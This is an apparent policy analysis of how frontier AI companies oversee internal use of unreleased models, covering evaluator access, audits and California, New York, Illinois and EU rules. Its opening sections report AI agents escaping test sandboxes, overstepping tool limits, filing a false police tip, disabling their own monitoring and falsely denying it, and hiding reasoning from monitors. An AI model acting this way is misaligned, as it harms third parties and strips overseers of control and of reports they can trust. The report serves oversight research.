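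Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The company found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is fairly reassuring about obvious cases of internet access, but the result depends on the initial scan and on an AI reviewer from the same family as the models under investigation.

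Anthropic could run the search only because it had kept the transcripts, and it found the January case partly because an outside group had asked to see them. The company now depends less on such searches because a classifier blocks attempts to break out of a test environment. Anthropic also ran automated monitors over recent evaluations of unreleased models and found several badly configured sandboxes that models had made use of, though none of this led to a break-in elsewhere.

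In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added milder cases. Claude had run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that was restricted or required payment, and bypassed limits on one of its tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It thought the cases it had found so far had done very little harm.

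In one of these cases, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website in July. The police later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", The Business Times reported in October 2026.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The ban lasts until the company has confirmed its security and monitoring measures, according to a Korean forum summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). Anthropic also thinks clearer instructions about what the model could do, and where, might have prevented some of the failures.

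The new rule covers evaluations but not ordinary internal use, where some of the behaviour occurred. A similar ban there would be hard to work under, because staff need the web for much of their work and give models vague instructions every day. Anthropic instead relies on training and several layers of safeguards for internal use, and METR has since questioned how strong its monitoring is.

In OpenAI's October cases, agents interfered with the monitoring itself. On 3 October an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off automatic alerts to the security team while repairing a testing system. An agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed a program's monitor while moving the program, then told the user it had not. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, but took routine coding instructions as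 permission to weaken them.

OpenAI discovered on 6 October that the monitor was missing. Neither ABC News nor The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports how long it had been missing, or how long the alerts were off before anyone noticed. OpenAI published both cases on 20 October. It had also seen several other agents launch software with the monitoring turned off.

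OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for the behaviour. It thought the agents might simply have been too persistent in completing their tasks, which it called "benign". It is working to make monitoring harder for models to disable and developing tests of whether they tend to evade it. A simple rule could take effect sooner: no agent should be able to change the monitoring that covers it, and any change should need approval from someone outside the project. The agent's false denial also means that a company has to check independently whether a monitor is running. Otherwise it may not learn that it has reason to withdraw approval.

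All these cases are public because the companies looked for them and chose to publish them. thezvi was sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports at first but came to value them because the company revealed mistakes it did not have to. He adds that this view assumes Anthropic is not leaving out the worst ones.

Fortune (2026) reports that outside researchers found OpenAI's agents had been using a German wiki as a message board. The activity stopped abruptly after people linked to OpenAI visited the site, and the researchers inferred that employees had found out and shut the agents down. OpenAI apparently did not disclose the episode.

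Under OpenAI's current policy, any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the company also searches for incidents itself. The Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements about whether to publish an incident. Because the group also advises on safeguards, an incident that embarrasses the company may also reflect badly on the group's advice.

### Limited use as a test

OpenAI concluded from these failures that limited use reveals problems that tests miss. But relying on limited use means that a model faces its first realistic test inside the company's own systems. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI describes moving a model out of the sandbox as a large change in risk, because the model's actions can then directly affect the systems the company uses to develop and run its products.

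The long-running model is weaker evidence than it first appears for OpenAI's view that no set of tests can cover everything. The public posting happened during an internal evaluation, and the attempt to obtain private solutions also seems to have taken place in a test-like setting. Better tests with longer tasks might therefore have exposed some of the same behaviour before staff had access. OpenAI may still be right, but the case is also a good argument for longer tests.

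Limited use does have one clear advantage in the number and variety of sessions it provides. If 50 employees each run 20 sessions a day for ten working days, they will run 10,000 sessions, and a failure that occurs once in 1,000 sessions will almost certainly appear. One that occurs once in 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing. If the company then opens the model to 3,000 employees who use it at the same rate, they will run 300,000 sessions in a five-day week, and the rarer failure will probably occur about three times. Close monitoring therefore has to continue after the trial ends.

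The calculation assumes that someone notices each failure. The long-running model made its failures easy to notice by posting its results publicly and telling users what it was doing. thezvi suspects that people have been lucky, since they may only hear about escapes when the model later reports its work. Limited use would reveal much less about a model that hid its misconduct, and each success might persuade the company to give it more access.

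He also distinguishes between looking for the underlying cause of a failure found in a trial and fixing each symptom and carrying on. A company that only fixes symptoms may end up with a model that has learned to avoid setting off any known alarm. OpenAI tried to address a cause with its training on remembering instructions, though that cause may not have been the most important one.

OpenAI has since made a model's first use outside the sandbox less risky. Before internal use, it tests how the model behaves and how easily people can monitor it. It applies the same misuse filters to internal use as to public use. By default, an automatic reviewer must check risky actions when employees use its coding agent.

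Limited use is a reasonable way to look for failures that are fairly common, easy to see and reversible, but a poor way to find out whether a model would damage the next model's training data or publish the company's secrets, because a single failure of that kind could do serious harm. The company should withhold the permissions that make such failures possible until it has other evidence, even if the model has behaved well for weeks.

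## Outside checks on the company's decision

At frontier companies, the people who decide whether staff may use a new model work for the company that gains from its use. The company chooses the tests, runs them, writes the risk assessment and accepts the risk. This can distort the result even if everyone acts in good faith. A team that wants the model for its own experiments will tend to read an unclear result as reassuring, and so will the colleagues who check its work. The company also controls what outsiders learn. In its private risk report in August, for instance, Anthropic was less confident than in the public version that AI had not yet doubled the pace of research.

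### METR's review of the misalignment argument

On 20 October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues published a review for METR of Anthropic's case that its models of 15 July, including Model 2, were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. They relied only on the internal version of the risk report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the text, but it redacted nothing. Its feedback led only to small changes in wording and a better method for METR's experiments, and did not change the conclusions.

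The reviewers agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, gives the METR reviewers' reasons. Much of Anthropic's argument depends on tests of whether its models can hide misconduct. The reviewers considered these tests a poor guide to whether a model could evade the monitoring of internal use, because the tests don't cover tactics such as persuading a monitor that a harmful action is legitimate. Models have since used such tactics in real incidents. Some incidents also fit the kind of severe misalignment that appears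 only in narrow circumstances, which weakens Anthropic's whole argument that such misalignment is unlikely.

Anthropic's internal version included examples, withheld from the public, of worrying behaviour and of how the monitoring had responded. After reading them, the reviewers thought that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and that the risk was higher for the two routes that involve sabotaging safety research. These examples matter a great deal for research use because a model could take either route while doing work that staff had given it, without having to escape. The reviewers recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted items.

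METR also recommended that Anthropic have people test the monitoring system end to end by trying to get harmful actions past it. It also wanted Anthropic to add to its list of dangers the possibility that AI could undermine the company's own decisions about safety. That danger applies to pre-use review whenever models help to write tests, grade answers or criticise a risk assessment.

A low risk that depends on limited capability will not stay low for long if models keep improving. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model would attempt something catastrophic, a 1% chance that it would be able to carry it out, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. The overall risk is 0.01%. If the next model is able to carry it out half the time and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 0.5%. The safeguards would have to fail only 1% of the time to bring the risk back to 0.01%. METR's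 agreement about the July models is therefore weak support for using their successors.

METR also agreed with the conclusion about automated research in Anthropic's February report, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had been limited to Anthropic's evidence. It published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report. Outside review can evidently improve a company's published argument, but METR's had no bearing on whether staff could start using Opus 4.6, since it was published 73 days after the report.

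### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators ongoing access. These outside assessors work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks.

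The first team, from METR, started the following month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving the team employee-like access. According to 春夏冬, six METR employees received company hardware, a place to work, and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk.

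Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models, though it can approve exceptions. It argues that architecture rarely matters for assessing risk, and that a leak could do a lot of damage because evaluators also work with its competitors. The six evaluators must also keep their work separate from the rest of METR, even from researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

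What evaluators may publish depends on their agreement with the company. At the lowest of Anthropic's three levels, Anthropic decides what they see and must approve anything they publish. At the second level, they see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions only within agreed categories, and the evaluators can say whether they thought a redaction was justified. At the third level, METR has the same publishing rights and much greater access.

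Anthropic still decides whether a passage falls into one of the categories, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out. Unless METR told them, readers would not know that an important finding was missing.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's November assessment of research acceleration, a broader right than the one it had described in October. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

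METR had only one document in October and could publish everything it wrote about it. It had seen far more by November, but readers had to take more of its conclusions on trust. Some of this is unavoidable, because the facts that best explain why a model has improved are often the ones a competitor would most like to have. METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it harder to accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence behind it.

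### What other companies have agreed to

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Amodei's September commitment by saying that OpenAI would do the same, according to 春夏冬. Apollo Research has since announced a pilot with OpenAI, which *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes as a first step towards an embedded evaluation. METR tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, Claims Journal reported in October (*AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System*, 2026).

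Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a more limited exercise, a pilot assessment of the risks from misaligned agents working inside the four companies. The assessment, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covered 16 February to 16 March.

Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. This pledge is much weaker than a promise of employee-like access. As Anthropic describes it, a company could probably meet it by hiring an auditor to read one report a year.

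Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR. The consulting company Accenture, through its AI business, Faculty, will evaluate models, assess their alignment and test safeguards. Anthropic estimated in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each partner would invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. It acknowledged that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

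### How independent the evaluators are

The harshest criticism of Anthropic's choice of METR is *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). It argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only the authority that Anthropic lets it keep. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the rules for financial auditors.

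METR's record partly answers the concern that Anthropic has captured it. METR has said publicly that Anthropic's reports did not support their conclusions and that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked, which a captured reviewer would be unlikely to do. Gyges also wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms for METR's team, under which Anthropic gives up its veto over publication. The point about authority still stands, because Anthropic chose to let METR in and no outside body requires it to continue.

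Anthropic's search for unauthorised internet access this summer illustrates the complaint about staff. The first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Six evaluators each reading 100 transcripts a day would need about 42 years to read them all. They could check a random sample in a week, but to find rare events they would have to rely on automated searches, perhaps by Claude itself.

Funding is another difficulty. Anthropic's standard for independence requires evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally, but it pays Accenture directly for its work. Accenture is large enough not to need any one client, though the team doing the work might. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic would prefer a pooled fund or government money, neither of which exists yet, and that it is discussing trials in which METR and other nonprofits would use their own funds. Anthropic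 aims to have a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators.

Independence and access are also of little use without good methods. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, says that results are hard to compare when evaluators use inconsistent methods, and that an evaluator who tests only a model can miss the effect of the software around it, EconoTimes reports. For internal use, that software includes the company's own coding tools and permissions, which outside evaluators can examine properly only with access inside the company.

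### Before staff get access, or only afterwards

No published account describes an outsider taking part in the decision to let staff use a frontier model for the first time. Anthropic's own teams ran the 24-hour test of Mythos Preview. METR's pilot in February and March assessed agents that the companies were already using, and its review of the July models came out 97 days after the date the risk report describes. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) used the unredacted report but covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which customers were already using.

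An evaluation described as "predeployment" may take place after staff have had access to the model for weeks, because the term usually means before public release. METR uses the term for its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Thorough outside review takes too long for a company that wants to start using a model after a day or two. For its pilot review of Anthropic's February assessment of chemical and biological risks, SecureBio received the unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material, then asked more than 70 follow-up questions over two months, according to 春夏冬.

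Embedded evaluators could work much faster because they would already know the company's tests, monitoring and past failures when a new model arrived. They can also follow a model during training. But the terms Anthropic has announced do not appear to require it to wait for METR's opinion before giving staff access to a model, or to guarantee that METR will have the results of the pre-use review before anyone acts on them.

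### Internal audit and staff reports

Banks and other large companies also have internal auditors, employees who check whether the company follows its own procedures and whether those procedures work. They usually report to the board so that they stay independent of the managers they examine. An AI company could have internal auditors check its pre-use reviews without sharing secrets with outsiders.

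An ordinary audit would have been well suited to some of this year's failures. An auditor who listed every exemption each quarter could have found that misuse filters had stayed off on Anthropic's contractor platforms. An auditor could also have established from the records whether staff got Mythos Preview before or after Anthropic published its February risk report, and what the company had determined about the model by then.

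Auditors are better at checking whether a review happened than at judging its quality. Judging whether a test of covert ability is adequate takes the same expertise as designing it, and most people with that expertise already work on models. Anthropic's Stress-Testing Team has the expertise and has reviewed earlier risk reports. But criticising colleagues' arguments does not in itself give the team the right to inspect any record and take the result to the board.

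Staff can report a problem without waiting for an audit, for instance through Anthropic's anonymous reporting channel. Such a channel works better when more people can see the problem. If 20 employees know and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. If only two know, the chance is 19%. Sharing the unredacted risk report with at least 200 people therefore makes the channel more useful.

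The wording of the policy also affects how easily employees can report a breach. An employee can easily report that nobody ran a required test, but would find it much harder to report a breach of a rule that depends on the company's own determination.

### Employees' doubts about unreleased models

Some employees have taken their worries to the press. In November, the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. It cites more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates, who described the models as difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit first.

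This is good evidence that people inside the companies disagree, but it cannot show how common the doubts are. Both companies have thousands of employees, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. Readers also can't tell which models the sources meant or how much of the evidence they had seen.

The sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" to satisfy monitors. In August, Anthropic had argued in its risk assessment that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities. These claims could both be true if the sources were describing newer models or ones at OpenAI. An embedded evaluator could find out whether that is the case, unlike a newspaper reader.

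The companies have also debated whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use. That would leave the risks of internal use in place. An Anthropic spokesperson seemed to accept this, telling Axios that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, but this reply does not address internal use.

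### Who could stop a model

| Check | Timing | Access | Independence | Power to stop internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's October review | Months after use began | Internal risk report | Outside group, but Anthropic could veto publication | None |
| METR's embedded team | Continuous since October 2026 | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment staff | Outside group with publishing rights and some social ties to AI companies | None announced |
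| Accenture | Early stage | Less than METR's | Outside company that Anthropic pays | None announced |
| Internal audit | Could take place before or during use | Potentially all records | Employees who report to the board | Only through the board |
| Staff reports | Whenever someone notices a problem | What the person sees at work | Employees, who can stay anonymous | Only through management or the board |
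| Press reports | Usually after the event | What sources choose to share | Outside the company | None, apart from public pressure |

The most independent reviewers tend to get involved late and see little, while the people who could act in time mostly work for the company. METR's embedded team is the best candidate for a check that is both independent and timely, since it has access and the right to publish. It has no binding power to stop the company from using a model in its own research and development, and such power would have to come from the company's own rules or from a government.

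Anthropic could make better use of METR without giving it a veto. Research leaders could send METR the results of each pre-use review before they decide, and METR could reply with a short written opinion. If the leaders went ahead against its advice, the board would receive the opinion the same day. METR could later publish the date it received the results, the date staff got the model, and whether it had agreed.

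## What companies must report and what they disclose

As of December 2026, no law in force in California, New York or the European Union requires a company to get official approval before its staff use a new frontier model. California requires large developers to publish how they manage the risks of internal use and to send the state confidential summaries of their assessments. New York and Illinois will require much the same from 1 January 2027. It is still unsettled whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that only its developer uses.

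### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It places its main duties on developers with revenues above $500 million in the previous year, for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A very capable model can fall below this computing threshold if its developer trained it efficiently.

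The Act requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model "or use it extensively internally". This last requirement comes closest to regulating the decision to start using a model, but the Act doesn't define "extensively". Delaney and colleagues add that the Act sets no minimum standard for the company's plan, so a company that promised only a one-hour review would comply by holding one.

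Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. On a literal reading, this clause requires the company only to summarise the assessments it has made, not to make any, so the company's own framework determines how much it has to send. The public cannot obtain the summaries through records requests. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, but late amendments removed that requirement, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature.

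Even the state, which receives summaries every three months, may learn about a model late. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it. If the summaries' due dates are unrelated to a model's timetable, the chance that one falls within a given 42-day period is about 46% (42 ÷ 91).

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the listed incidents involve actual injury or a catastrophe. The Act defines a catastrophe as a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts even if no one is injured, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially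 higher catastrophic risk.

The OpenAI agent that removed a program's monitor in October and then denied it might meet this definition, depending on how much evidence the episode provides about catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it probably wouldn't qualify unless the models also deceived OpenAI. A company may therefore not have to report a serious failure during internal use.

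The Act forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were made reasonably and in good faith. The late amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for large companies. They also removed contractors from the Act's whistleblower protections. The Act would probably not have protected any of the roughly 50,000 people on Anthropic's contractor platforms if they had reported the missing misuse filters.

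### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Its rules on published frameworks (New York State Senate, 2026, *Section 1421 Transparency requirements*) closely follow California's, including the undefined phrase about extensive internal use.

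New York's reporting rules are stricter than California's. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a developer needs the state office's agreement to send its internal-use summaries on a schedule other than every three months, while in California it only has to inform the state. This could matter for Anthropic, whose policy allows up to six months between risk reports. New York also requires companies to report critical incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred.

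Developers must also register with the state. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened and that the attorney general set up an enforcement unit in November. The office will publish a list of registered developers and can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). A year's delay would cost only $365,000, so the list is probably more useful than the fine.

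Illinois enacted the third such state law, SB 315, in July. Large developers will have to send summaries of internal-use risk to the state's emergency management agency every three months, or on another reasonable schedule (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). Illinois is also the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor could check whether a company held the review it promised in its framework. But a company does not need an audit before its staff use a model, so they may have been using it for months when the auditor arrives.

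### Whether the EU AI Act covers internal use

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million, far more than any penalty in the state laws. The EU's AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

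These powers affect the decision on internal use only if the Act applies to a model before release. Whether it does is disputed, because the Act treats models and systems differently. A system is a model together with the software and tools around it. The Act covers a company that puts a *system* into service for its own use in the EU, but for general-purpose *models*, the same article mentions only "placing on the market". Read literally, this could mean that the Act doesn't apply to a model until the company offers it to someone else.

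Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) rejects this reading, arguing that staff almost always use a model that engineers have connected to a codebase, tools and permissions, which makes it part of a system. Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, treats a model as placed on the market once its developer has built it into a system that is put into service. Apollo Research also relies on provisions that cover people in the EU who use a system and foreign systems whose output is used in the EU.

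A company could instead rely on the AI Act's exemption for models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development. Apollo Research's memorandum *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that this exemption is narrow, because requiring research to be the "sole purpose" is a demanding condition and the Act treats product-oriented research differently. A model trained only to study deception would probably be exempt, but one that helps build a commercial product probably would not. The Commission could still read the exemption more broadly, for example to include very large scientific projects.

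The last objection relies on a clause that excludes research, testing and development before a system is placed on the market or put into service. Apollo Research replies that internal deployment counts as putting a system into service, so the clause exempts only work done before then. This reply doesn't settle where testing ends and use begins, which is just as unclear inside the companies, where an engineer may keep code that a checkpoint wrote during a test.

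The case that the law covers in-house models seems stronger overall, and Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that these models are out of scope. But the case depends partly on a recital, which helps interpret the law but isn't binding by itself. It also requires some connection with the EU, so it is much weaker if only staff in San Francisco use a model and nobody in Europe uses its output.

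The EU's code of practice, which companies can voluntarily sign to show compliance, goes into more detail. Delaney and colleagues note that signatories must assess whether a model could automate AI research, and protect against models that steal their own weights or commit sabotage. A signatory's report on a model must also describe how the company has used it to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The state laws require nothing this specific about research use. However, the report is due when a model goes on the market, so a regulator might never receive one for an unreleased model such as Anthropic's Model 2.

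| Law | Status in December 2026 | Regular reports on internal use | Deadline for serious incidents | Approval before internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Confidential summary every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | The same, but the state must agree to a different schedule | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | No |
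| Illinois SB 315 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | 72 hours | No |
| EU AI Act and code | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 | None specific to internal use | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on severity | No |

### Three gaps in the rules

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper examined these laws in January 2026, before Illinois had acted and before the EU could enforce its rules. They also covered the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA), a federal bill from September 2025. All four frameworks have the same three gaps, though in different forms.

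| Gap | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | AIREA (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear scope | The rule for internal models is untested | "Extensive" use is undefined, and there is no register of developers | "Extensive" use is undefined, and the model needs a link to New York | The ban on non-compliant deployment applies only once a model leaves the developer's custody |
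| Fixed checks on systems that keep changing | The company decides whether a change is material | Quarterly summaries, with other triggers set by the company | The same as California | Treats deployment as a single event |
| Missing information | Detailed reports are due only when a model goes on the market | Summaries without the underlying data, and no independent verification | The same, though registration identifies the developers | Officials can demand code and weights but must know whom to ask |

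The second gap has the same cause as the small-update problem in the companies' own policies. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then changes every day through fine-tuning, new tools and new work. By March the system may be much more capable, but if the company judged each change to be minor, it never had to report one. The company eventually submits its own description of the system in a quarterly summary, but by then the description is out of date. The EU code handles this somewhat better than the state laws because it names access to additional tools as a reason to update a report, though the company still judges whether the update is necessary.

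The third gap is that a regulator can't see the facts that would establish its powers over an internal model, such as how much computing power the company used and what the model does. Regulators normally establish that an activity is within their powers before they demand information about it, but here they would need some of that information first. Under AIREA, a company could run a powerful internal model for years in breach of its duty to cooperate, and officials might find out only from a whistleblower.

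Officials will know from New York's register which companies to ask, but not which models those companies use. The Illinois audits may help more, depending on whether auditors can see unreleased models.

### Two proposals for better reports

The state laws let developers decide what a summary contains. In 2026, two groups of researchers proposed what it should contain, and their proposals differ enough to be worth combining.

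Delaney and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, want each report to argue that internal use is acceptably safe. The argument covers two dangers, a misbehaving model and a malicious employee, and asks the same questions about both:

- Means: whether the model or employee is able to cause serious harm without detection. Evidence includes tests of research ability and of how much reasoning a model can do out of sight.
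- Motive: whether they are inclined to. For a model, the evidence includes tests with apparently unmonitored chances to misbehave, and a deliberately broad list of real incidents.
- Opportunity: whether their permissions, and the monitoring around them, would let them do it.

Delaney and colleagues expect arguments based on a model's lack of means to weaken first as models improve. METR relied mainly on such arguments when it agreed with Anthropic's low rating. Delaney and colleagues also ask companies to present the best counterarguments to their own conclusions and to explain any evidence they leave out.

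A company needs to write a new report when an internal system is riskier than any it has released and something has undermined its previous safety argument. It should then update the regulator within 14 days. If Anthropic's earlier argument had stopped applying on Mythos Preview's first day of use, the update would have been due by 10 March, four weeks before the model's announcement. A quarterly report covers changes that build up slowly.

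Delaney and colleagues treat adding a single tool as a minor change that doesn't by itself bring a system into scope. That is sensible for most tools, but not for write access to the training code, which can matter more than a new model. A better rule would make an exception for any permission that lets a model affect the training, testing or monitoring of other models.

Charnock and colleagues concentrate on facts that outsiders could compare across companies. They list 15 questions about capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Companies would answer them every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change, whether or not they were releasing a product. They also want companies to report new kinds of privileged work even if the company thinks its old safety argument still holds. Some of these changes would go unreported under the other proposal.

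Charnock and colleagues would ask these questions first if a company will answer only a few: How do its internal models differ from its public ones? What safeguards apply to the internal models? Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how would it respond to them? What share of changes to its training pipeline does a human expert review?

### What the four companies have published

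Measured against these four questions, Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed far more than Google DeepMind and Meta.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do internal models differ from public ones? | Compared Model 2 with Mythos 5 on several measures | Described some unreleased models, mostly after incidents | No regular comparison known | No regular comparison known |
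| What safeguards apply? | Pre-use tests, limits on early use, a classifier that blocks escapes | Sandboxes, misuse filters, automatic review of risky actions | Background checks and access limits for staff; examples of possible safeguards for high-stakes use | General commitments in its framework |
| What does the company monitor, and how does it respond? | Published incidents and some of its methods, but withheld examples that METR found important | Published incidents, alert targets and its system for stopping models | General approach in its framework | Promises regular assessments of internal use |
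| What share of training changes does an expert review? | No public figure known | No public figure known | No public figure known | No public figure known |

Some of the difference in what companies disclose comes from events in 2026. OpenAI explained much of its monitoring after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic published several of its lapses after searching old transcripts. A company with no published incidents may have had none, may not have looked for them, or may have chosen not to disclose them. Its framework won't show which, so ranking the companies' safety by how many failures they admit would be a mistake.

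Google has published some figures on its agents' success at internal work, which Naam compared with public benchmarks. All four companies also gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its pilot assessment in February and March. The assessment is better evidence than a company's own statement, though it took place once and covered four weeks.

Anthropic has published evidence under all three headings for misbehaving models in the longer list from Delaney and colleagues. Its risk reports discuss covert ability (means), alignment tests and reward hacking (motive), and monitoring (opportunity). The public evidence on monitoring is the most limited because Anthropic redacted many of the details. OpenAI has given unusually detailed figures on what its agents can do and how quickly it expects to stop them. All of the companies have published little evidence on malicious employees,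 such as how many people failed a background check or how often staff broke access rules. Delaney and colleagues would keep most of that confidential.

Charnock and colleagues also ask whether companies have tried to defeat their own safeguards. They cite David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. These findings don't count against Anthropic, which invited the test, but they suggest that a report that only lists the monitors in place could be badly misleading.

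The unanswered question about expert review may be the most informative of the four. The code that Anthropic's contributors merge has increased eightfold. If staff once read all of it and still had time to read only the same amount, they would now read about an eighth. AI reviewers could cover the rest, but then models would be checking the work of other models, possibly from the same family. A fall in the share of code that experts review would show the company's dependence on its models more directly than a benchmark score. Charnock and colleagues concede that the figure could reveal weaknesses in oversight and may be better suited to private reports.

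### The case for secrecy

Companies have some good reasons for withholding information. A dishonest employee could use a precise description of the monitoring to avoid it. Delaney and colleagues add that a misbehaving model might read the same report, which is a realistic concern because models search the web and learn from public text. Delaney and colleagues would put information on insider threats in a separate confidential annex, for the same reason that companies rarely publish the results of attacks on their own networks.

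Trade secrets are a more general concern. The share of computing power that a company spends on internal models could reveal its research strategy or show competitors that a new model is coming. If that share rises sharply, rivals may speed up their own automated research. Publication may also make companies less willing to look for problems, because anything they find could damage their reputation.

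Charnock and colleagues address most of these concerns by proposing that the public get general descriptions, sometimes after a delay, while regulators and trusted evaluators get the details through secure channels like those auditors already use. Companies could report computing power as a ratio or trend. SB 53 similarly lets companies redact trade secrets and security details from published documents, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

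Confidential reporting addresses the security concern fairly well. It does less to address the concern about reputation, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, because a regulator may also be alarmed by what it reads. It also doesn't help much if nobody checks the reports. California receives summaries without the evaluation data behind them, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either state law for checking their accuracy. Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, since their statements leave a record. That seems too optimistic when the record is a confidential summary, because outside experts cannot compare it with later events.

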